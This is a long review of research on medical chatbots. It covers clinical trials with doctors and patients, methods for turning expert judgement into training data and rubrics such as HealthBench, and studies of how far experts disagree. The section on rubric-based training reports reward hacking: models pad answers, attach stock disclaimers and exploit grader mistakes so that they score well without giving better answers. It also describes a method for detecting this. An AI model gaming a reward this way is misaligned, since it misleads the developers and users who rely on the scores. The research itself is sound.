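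The trial provides little evidence on whether greater medical knowledge helps people use a chatbot. Fully qualified doctors gained an estimated 0.5 points from GPT-4 and trainees gained three, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The test also hardly distinguished between the two groups, since the median score without GPT-4 was 75% for qualified doctors and 74% for trainees. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month gained about five points, while less frequent users gained nothing, but that comparison was also too uncertain to support a conclusion.

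GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but experts had prepared its input. Clinicians had already examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and summarised them in writing, and the researchers had refined the prompt over several attempts. A doctor in a clinic has to do much of that work before a model can be useful. The doctors in the trial may have written worse prompts, or they may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

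Doctors gained more in some other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered treatment questions that often had no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, so extra thinking time may explain part of the improvement.

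Changing how the chatbot works with doctors may also improve results, without the doctors needing to know more medicine. *From Tool to Teammate* gave GPT-4 instructions for collaborating on a diagnosis and tested it with 70 clinicians. They scored 85% and 82% in two versions of the process, compared with 75% without the chatbot. GPT-4 alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

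The largest improvement, 27.5 points after adjustment, came in the Pakistani trial of doctors trained to use AI. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists prompt writing as part of their course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

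Even so, doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. The lead researcher told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that GPT-4o seemed to have missed. The missed warning signs are evidence that the doctors contributed something the model lacked, since recognising them depends on medical knowledge. The percentage alone doesn't show this, because when scores vary from case to case, the weaker side will do better in some cases by chance.

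Like the Pakistani trial, a trial on childhood asthma can't isolate the effect of training, because its two groups differed in both their training and their tools. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group trained for five minutes in ChatGPT and then used it, while the other trained in searching the medical literature and then used ordinary internet searches.

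Specialists may also benefit when a case goes beyond their usual work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a Google medical model, on complex heart cases. With its help, they made fewer errors, and evaluators more often preferred their assessments. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, but they usually caught them, and the model corrected itself when asked about them. They knew enough to question the model, but its advice could still improve their work. This is consistent with the Claude Code study's finding that people don't need to be at the very top of a field to benefit.

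Better scores on written cases may not lead to better care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a 2025 trial that followed 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care but are not fully qualified doctors, used an electronic record system with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it.

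After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. With fewer than 200 failures in total, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though its results make a very large one unlikely. Most patients in both groups did well, so even excellent advice could have prevented few failures.

### When patients use chatbots themselves

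Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people without medical training use a chatbot for health advice. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as gallstones or pneumonia. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

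The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People using their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using the models. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and most people in each group chose wrongly.

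The transcripts show roughly where the information was lost. A relevant condition came up in an average of about 69% of the conversations, so the rate had already dropped by 26 percentage points before participants chose an answer. It dropped by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. Participants therefore lost at least as much by failing to use what the model had told them as by failing to get a relevant suggestion.

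The first loss happened partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, people mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people gave very similar accounts of symptoms caused by bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

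Lack of medical knowledge probably contributed more to the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. A doctor would presumably have been much better at ruling out the wrong ones, but the trial had no comparison group of doctors.

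The trials with doctors can't fill this gap because they used harder cases and scored them differently. *Large Language Models for Endodontic Symptom Assessment and Treatment Planning* came closer to a direct comparison by presenting the same dental cases to chatbots in a doctor's wording and in a patient's. The quality of the answers varied with the expertise reflected in the prompt. However, the study used prepared templates, so it didn't measure what real patients would think to mention or how they would act on the advice.

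Such differences mattered when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model acting as a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult. This is another reason to be cautious about the simulated experts in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

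Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Doctors routinely ask about symptoms because patients often don't know which ones matter. If a chatbot can do this reliably, users will need less medical knowledge to describe their problem, though they will still have to decide whether to follow the advice.

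## How expert judgement becomes criteria and training data

A doctor who corrects a chatbot's mistake usually improves only her own conversation. If developers want her judgement to affect other users, they need a record of it to train or test a model with. They might ask her to write a good answer, choose between two answers, criticise one, or list the criteria a good answer must meet. Each kind of record leaves out part of what she knows, so a model trained on it won't learn that part.

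### Example answers

The most direct method is to have an expert answer a question the way she would want the model to, then train the model to imitate her answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make her wording a more probable reply to that question. Her example can convey tacit knowledge, because she doesn't need to explain why she put a warning first or avoided a technical term.

An expert's example answer doesn't show which of its features matter. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, four to six clinicians independently answered each question, using 94 words on average. Models typically used 200 to 500. A model trained on the clinicians' answers would probably learn to be brief, even if the clinicians were brief only because they were busy. A single example also doesn't show which other answers the expert would have accepted or rejected. One remedy is to extract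 the important points from the answer and give each a weight, as *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) does with clinicians' answers.

Good examples are also hard to collect. The university team that Szymanski and colleagues followed for twelve weeks wanted its teaching chatbot to learn from real consultations between teaching experts and instructors. These took place there every day, but recording them would have required consent, discouraged some instructors and changed conversations that depended on trust. So the team instead staged a few consultations with four participants. The transcripts needed a lot of cleaning, and people didn't talk the way they type to a chatbot.

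The developers then built a simulated instructor that asked questions, and experts wrote the answers, producing more than 130 dialogues. The team considered these good enough for evaluation but too few and too similar for training, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and only assessed the chatbot after training on them, so bad teaching advice in them could have gone into training without any expert seeing it.

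Getting more dialogues from the experts would also have been difficult. One expert could do only two or three in a 15-to-20-minute sitting before the simulated instructor's problems became repetitive. That expert then started picking unusual problems to stay interested, which could leave ordinary ones underrepresented. Experts also found that short typed replies didn't convey the reasoning behind their advice. Szymanski and colleagues suggest having experts think aloud or demonstrate their work, which would capture more of that reasoning but take longer to turn into data.

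### Preference comparisons

Choosing the better of two answers is usually much quicker than writing one. To learn from many such choices, developers train a reward model. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, describe the most common way to do this, which uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted preference:

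chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict that people will prefer each answer 50% of the time. A gap of 1 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

During training, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. If it gave answer A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the expert chooses A and 1.31 when she chooses B. The larger penalty produces a larger adjustment, which brings the model's scores closer to her judgement. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

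A comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. Suppose a dietitian prefers a reply because it doesn't praise a soup's potassium content to someone with kidney disease. If that reply is also shorter and friendlier, this choice alone doesn't show the reward model which difference mattered. A large and varied set of comparisons can separate these explanations, but experts' time is expensive and rare mistakes may appear in only a few pairs.

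Comparisons also lose information about absolute quality. Because the formula uses only the gap between two scores, adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. An expert who thinks both answers are dangerous still has to pick one, and the data records only that she preferred it to the other. Information about disagreement is also lost, since a 73% preference produces the same gap whether experts are split or one expert keeps changing her mind.

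### Written critiques

A written critique can include the reason for a judgement. Developers have used criticism of individual outputs to improve code, dialogue and summaries, often by having the model revise what it wrote. Turning one criticism into a lasting change is harder, because people rarely say when the criticism applies.

Stephan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss. If a developer adds this sentence to the prompt, the model may also stop using emojis in other messages, a problem they call overgeneralisation. This could do harm in expert work. A dietitian who criticises an answer for not warning about potassium may be thinking only of clients with kidney disease, but a model could start warning everyone off foods that are good for most of them.

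Their method, C3PO, trains the model on where the feedback applies and where it doesn't. Take the instruction to answer specific Python questions with nothing but code. GPT-4 first writes prompts to which this applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. The model answers each prompt, then revises its answer to follow the feedback, which creates a pair in which the revised answer counts as the better one. GPT-4 also writes prompts that look related but shouldn't trigger the change, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. Finally, the researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection. Training then minimises a total penalty:

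total penalty = failure to favour the revised answers + λ₁ × change on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × change on similar-looking prompts

The two λ values set how strongly training preserves the model's existing behaviour. Models trained this way followed the feedback about as well as models given it in their prompt, and overgeneralised 30% less.

The method's main weakness for expert use is that GPT-4 decides where the feedback applies. That is reasonable for feedback about emojis, but knowing which clients need a potassium warning is a large part of a dietitian's expertise. She could check the generated prompts before training, although Stephan and colleagues designed the method to need no human input after the original sentence.

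Since then, much of the research on written feedback has turned to lists of criteria for individual questions. This partly avoids the problem with scope, because the expert specifies what one particular answer needs. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses lists written by physicians for distillation, which here means training a model to respond without the list as it would with it. The model still has to apply the right lessons to new questions.

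### Rubrics

A rubric lists criteria and usually assigns points to each. Suppose a client with advanced kidney disease asks a chatbot whether a canned soup suits her and how she could give it more flavour. A dietitian might write three criteria, and a model judge would decide whether each one applies to the chatbot's answer:

| Criterion | Points | Applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the soup's potassium may be a problem for her | +5 | Yes |
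| Suggests an alternative with less potassium | +3 | No |
| Recommends a salt substitute made with potassium | −4 | Yes |

The score is the sum of the points that apply, divided by all the positive points available:

score = (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8 = 0.125

The rubric preserves much more of the dietitian's judgement than a preference comparison would. A developer can see that the answer scored badly because of the salt substitute and can grade a new model against the same rubric without asking her again.

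Like written instructions, rubrics are limited to what their authors thought to include. Their weights also look more precise than they are. *GAPS* (2025) criticises rubric-based medical tests because people choose the criteria and weights without a clear rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. In the example, nothing in the rubric explains why the potassium warning is worth 5 points rather than 10.

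Adding up points can also hide a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It proposes grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. The dietitian could, for example, give no credit for the potassium warning if the answer also recommends the salt substitute. *WHBench* instead deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 point for a formatting failure. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit below a minimum level of coverage that physicians helped to set.

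### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest well-known attempt to turn doctors' judgement into rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. They produced 5,000 simulated health conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades answers against them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have cited HealthBench results in their documentation for newer models.

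OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data from this check, in which 186 of the doctors made 60,896 judgements about whether answers met particular criteria. Doctors agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often.

This check covered only 34 "consensus criteria" that apply across many conversations, not the thousands that doctors wrote for individual conversations. It also tested whether doctors apply a criterion consistently, which is different from whether the criterion reflects good medicine.

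*Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, addresses the second question for a later version of the test, HealthBench Professional. It compared 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines and found support for 881 (89%). Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and didn't mention 67. For the other nine, the guidelines described the evidence or consensus as lacking. A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers checked its work by hand. After allowing for errors, they claim only that 86% of the criteria have support. This is a fairly good result, but a model that follows current guidelines will still lose points on some of the 28 contradicted criteria.

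OpenAI also tested whether doctors could improve on models' answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could raise the scores of answers from September 2024 models by editing them. Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on their own than the doctors did.

This is evidence that the models had become better at meeting doctors' written criteria, but weaker evidence that they had become better doctors. OpenAI acknowledges that physicians rarely answer patients in the style of a chatbot. Criteria that require particular facts also tend to favour long answers. The clinicians' answers in WHBench averaged 94 words, and it would be hard to cover 11 separate points at that length. In a real conversation, a doctor might reasonably leave out some of these points and wait for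 the patient's next question.

### Newer medical tests

OpenAI's 2026 follow-up, *HealthBench Professional*, covers clinicians' requests for help with their work, such as with a case, a document or medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. OpenAI chose the 525 test cases partly because they were difficult for its own models. The scoring also adjusts for length because automated judges can give longer answers higher grades, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes.

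GPT-5.4 still outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. It scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without the clinical product, while the physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. These results call for caution because OpenAI built both the test and the winning product, although choosing cases that its models found difficult should have put them at a disadvantage.

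An answer can be safe and accurate and still leave out half of what a rubric requires, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. When doctors tried the same product on 6,924 conversations before its launch, they rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. Those conversations were probably easier, but the two results also measure different things.

General medical scores can also hide differences between specialties. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health from the original HealthBench. A model searched for the conversations, and three clinicians reviewed its selection. The top five models scored between 0.61 and 0.63, too close to separate statistically.

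In three model families, the newest release scored below its predecessor. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620. The gap was marginal in the GPT family, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.624. The newer models may be slightly worse at these conversations, or they may write in a way that the 2025 rubrics reward less. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which.

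Two tests from September 2026 use new criteria for mental health. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI worked on with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, which covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. A ten-person panel that included both patients and clinicians guided *K-Bench* (2026). Patients may know better than most clinicians when a reply meant to be supportive feels dismissive, though they can't replace clinicians in judging suicide risk.

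### Training models on rubric scores

Developers can also use a rubric's score as a training reward, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The model writes several answers, a judge grades them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This type of training had worked mainly in areas like mathematics, where software can check the final answer. With rubrics, developers can apply it to medical advice and other work with no single correct answer.

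HealthBench is now also used to train models. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* used 2,000 HealthBench conversations for training and 2,500 others for testing, so a model can't simply memorise the test. But the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both sets, so a better score may partly reflect what these physicians tend to ask for.

Small choices in the scoring formula can also change what a model learns from the same expert judgement. Consider an answer to the kidney patient that recommends the potassium salt substitute and meets no other criterion. By the earlier formula, it scores −4/8, or −0.5. The version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises negative scores to zero, so this dangerous answer gets the same reward as an empty one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by awarding points for each penalty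 the answer avoids:

reward = (points for positive criteria met + points for penalties avoided) / all points, ignoring minus signs

The empty answer then scores 4/12, or 0.33, and the dangerous one scores 0. A dietitian who sets penalties carefully has good reason to ask which formula the developers will use.

A larger problem is that models can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers, a form of reward hacking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training made answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

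The criteria seem to have caused much of this. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as the fact that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer could earn those points by adding facts, and it would lose few for padding or new errors. A model could also meet a criterion about seeing a doctor by attaching a standard disclaimer to every answer. Experts find it much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could go wrong.

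Judges also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that they sometimes give an answer a high score on a criterion when it lacks the required information. To detect such problems, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. If the training judge accepts more and more criteria that the stronger judge rejects, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes. This comparison can't reveal a requirement that the experts left out, because both judges use the same rubric.

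### Who should write the criteria?

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so developers might prefer to get criteria from users or have a language model write them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared all three sources. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for tasks in their fields. So did ten lay users who had received help with nutrition or mathematics, and five models, including GPT-4o. All of them wrote criteria after reading the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three model-generated answers.

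These are typical examples:

| Task | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar and its possible effects in detail |
| Respond to an algebra mistake | Tell the student they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out anything wrong and ask questions to reteach it | Use suitable notation and step-by-step calculations |

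The experts' criteria were specific enough to distinguish a good answer from one that only sounds good. The models wrote many criteria, but these mostly restated the task. Before seeing any answers, models wrote an average of 10.0 criteria about dietary information, twice as many as the dietitians, but none that required follow-up questions. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring such questions, because good advice depends on a client's history and preferences.

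Lay users asked for clear layout from the start, whereas the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or plain language until they had read the answers. This matters because the intended users are also laypeople, and they get little use from correct advice they can't follow.

Some experts' criteria conflicted with models' criteria. A dietitian wanted an answer to avoid the term "glycaemic index", but a model's criterion called for an explanation of how the index relates to refined grains. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the later steps. If developers had used that criterion as a reward, they would have trained the chatbot to give the steps the teacher wanted left out.

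This was a small study with models from 2024 and deliberately simple instructions, so better prompting or newer models might produce better criteria. It also didn't test whether any group's criteria led to a better chatbot. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites evidence that scores become inflated when the same model writes the rubric and does the grading. This problem may remain even if models write more specific criteria.

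### Standards that change during grading

People often revise their standards while they grade, which Shankar and colleagues (2024) called "criteria drift". In the comparison of experts, lay users and models, one dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them. The models received the same answers but didn't add criteria about missing or harmful content.

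This drift is useful because it brings out tacit knowledge an expert couldn't have listed in advance. But reading the answers can narrow her view of what a good one looks like. After reading them, experts, lay users and models all began to write criteria about features the answers already had, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, then review some outputs if time allows. This seems sensible, since the early list preserves the expert's independent view and the review can fill its gaps, but they didn't test it against other approaches.

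Drift also makes earlier judgements out of date. Suppose a dietitian grades 100 answers and decides at the fortieth that sugar matters more than she had thought. Her first 39 grades reflect the old standard. If she is using a rubric, she can change the points for sugar and have a model regrade all 100 answers. If she has only recorded which of two answers she preferred, she has to review the pairs herself, because nothing in the data shows which choices depended on sugar.

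The team building the teaching chatbot could not rely on its experts to grade repeatedly, because the experts found it tedious to read full conversations, choose the relevant criteria and justify each score. The developers did the grading themselves, believing that the workshops had taught them roughly how the experts would judge. They adjusted the model judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, but small changes to the instructions could still alter the scores.

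They also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model, and doubted the value of any criterion on which most scores were perfect. That makes sense for comparing two models. But such a criterion could still be important for monitoring a chatbot over time, since an update might cause the chatbot to start failing it.

### Ownership and pay

The teaching experts were paid hourly, but several had reservations about how their knowledge would be used. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" and said, perhaps jokingly, that it might take their job. Most were confident that a chatbot couldn't replace them, partly because instructors confide in them about problems that could affect their careers. They trusted the project largely because colleagues at their university ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company.

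Individual contributions became harder to trace once the team had used the experts' dialogues to generate synthetic ones. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and agreements that limit reuse. They also suggest offering experts authorship or a share of the rights when their work shapes the finished system. These proposals would be easiest to apply in small projects where the developers know every contributor.

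The commercial market is far larger. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per contractor per day, though the average doesn't show how many hours they work or how much pay varies between professions. The article calls this gig work that helps make the contractors' own jobs obsolete. A rubric can remain useful to a developer for many generations of models after its writer has moved to another job.

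## How far experts agree with one another

Developers usually combine several experts' judgements when they build rubrics or train reward models. This works best when the experts' disagreements are random. In several fields, however, experts who independently rate the same output agree only modestly, and some disagree because they have different ideas of what a good answer is.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

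In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote 90 messages, varying how serious the problem was and how directly the person described it, and gave each one to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of any harm it could cause, without knowing which model had written it.

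Agreement was poor on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ranged from 0.09, for how well an answer made the chatbot's limits clear, to 0.30, for active listening. Even for active listening, differences between the answers accounted for less than a third of the variation in scores.

The psychiatrists' ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 are on average 0.67 points from their mean, and ratings of 4, 4 and 5 are 0.44 points from theirs. Jafari and colleagues describe disagreement as highest on suicide and self-harm (0.57), but it was marginally higher on hallucinations than on either. The differences between topics are modest, but it is worrying that experts disagreed more about suicide than about most other topics.

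The clearest conflict was over the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this scale. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

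In the interviews, the three psychiatrists also showed broader differences in outlook, though each outlook is a reasonable way to practise psychiatry. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances, because the same answer could suit one community and be wrong for another.

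These outlooks explain the scores for empathy and the chatbot's limits better than they explain the scores for harm. C's high harm scores mean that C saw the least danger, since 5 on the scale means no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues take them as a sign that C saw the most. The ICCs for harm were probably low partly because the psychiatrists considered most of the answers fairly safe, which left little variation between answers.

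With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how common each outlook is, or separate an outlook from the habits of the one person who held it. The psychiatrists also saw isolated answers, without a patient history or the chatbot's next reply. B pointed out that each rater had to imagine who was asking, and that the raters might imagine different people. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much their own ratings would vary if they repeated them.

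### Other professions and other tasks

Disagreement isn't limited to psychiatry. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Graders from the relevant occupation received a task and unlabelled pieces of finished work, and ranked them without being told which came from a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A grader's verdict counted as 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was:

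agreement = 1 − the difference between their verdicts

Two graders scored 0 if they chose opposite winners and half a point if only one declared a tie. Average agreement was 70.8%, which sounds much better than the psychiatrists' results but includes agreement by chance. Two graders who picked winners at random and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time. Correcting for that gives (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42. The true figure is probably lower, because ties and one-sided contests both increase chance agreement.

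Graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement could therefore fall as models improve, even if the graders are just as careful. HealthBench's doctors likewise disagreed most about middling answers, although Borgohain and Mariathas note that this pattern comes partly from how they measured quality.

Agreement also depends on what experts have to judge and how much of the answer they judge at once. For *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians assessed 300 answers to real patients' questions. A doctor, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had each answered the same 100 questions. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by judging up to six of its sentences separately. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa and scored the sentence ratings in two ways, which gives a range:

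| What the physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was medically correct | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Whether it was relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Whether it explained the risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

A physician can usually check a factual claim without reading the rest of the answer. Relevance is harder to judge from a single sentence, because advice to drink water may seem irrelevant until the next sentence explains that dehydration can cause the patient's headaches. Risks are hard to judge even from the whole answer, because the physician has to think of warnings that it doesn't contain. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the high Randolph's kappa for correctness doesn't show that the physicians spotted the same errors. The same was true of the nutrition experts' safety labels.

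When physicians rated whole answers, their correctness ratings also seem to have reflected other qualities. The doctor's answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated whole, but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians marked the whole answers down for being shorter and less elaborate than the models'.

Rating six sentences of an answer took 460 seconds on average, nearly twice as long as rating the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences gave similar results in about half the time. Rating only three is sensible for comparing models but riskier for approving individual answers, because if one sentence in a six-sentence answer is dangerous, a random choice of three will miss it half the time.

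The psychiatrists had not read whole conversations, but a Japanese study suggests that doing so isn't enough by itself to make experts agree more. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 complete sessions in which one AI system counselled another. They used scales from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Single-rater ICCs were between 0.20 and 0.26 for overall quality and three of the four specific skills.

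For the remaining skill, responding well to a client's arguments against changing, the ICC was only 0.03. The simulated clients hardly ever resisted, so the experts had almost no opportunity to see the skill. More difficult clients might have fixed this. The researchers also chose not to train the experts to interpret the scales the same way, partly because formal training in similar scales takes about 40 hours and would be hard to repeat for every study.

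### When clinicians do agree

Mental health experts can agree much more closely, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement was 0.77 by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

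The clinicians completed a form with 30 specific items, and scoring rules turned their responses into ratings, so they didn't have to decide for themselves what each rating meant. They also trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All of them worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have already shared its approach to risk. Outside clinicians with less training might agree less.

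The rules also settled the question that divided psychiatrists A and C by rating a chatbot that never mentions being an AI "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. Clinicians who disagree about how serious this omission is can still give the same rating by following the rule. High agreement therefore shows that the clinicians could apply Bentley and colleagues' standard consistently, but they might not have chosen that standard themselves.

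Some sharp disagreements remained. When two clinicians gave different ratings, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. This was partly due to the scoring. A single serious failure determined the rating for that aspect of safety, so two clinicians who differed on just one item could end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, also refined their criteria for chatbots' conversations with teenagers over 11 rounds of clinician review, discussion and scoring. Three clinicians then assessed each of 30 conversations, and at least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 judgements. This is weak evidence of agreement, because most of the judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all, and when three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two always give the same answer.

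### Three causes and their remedies

Expert ratings are noisy because experts get tired, misread things and change their minds. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice. When the cells were abnormal but not clearly cancerous, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Researchers can measure this noise by giving experts some of the same items again without telling them. Remedies include shorter sessions, dropping careless raters and averaging more ratings.

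Few studies properly check whether an expert would rate the same answer the same way twice. Bologna and colleagues repeated only six answers per physician, too few for a firm conclusion, and none of HealthBench's doctors judged the same case twice. Without repeated ratings, researchers can easily mistake an expert's own inconsistency for a difference of opinion between experts, or the reverse.

Experts may disagree because the criteria are unclear or information is missing. They may share a standard but interpret the question differently, as Balloccu and colleagues' nutrition experts did when they argued about what "safe" meant. The remedy is to define terms, split up criteria that combine several questions, and supply the facts experts need. Bologna and colleagues' results suggest that it also helps to match the amount of text experts judge at a time to the question, using single sentences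 for factual accuracy and whole answers for relevance.

HealthBench provides some evidence that doctors disagree more when information is missing. Its doctors disagreed about 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was also 13% for cases in which medicine itself has no settled answer. This is encouraging because developers can add missing context, even though they can't settle open medical questions. Adding context might reduce disagreement only slightly, however, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

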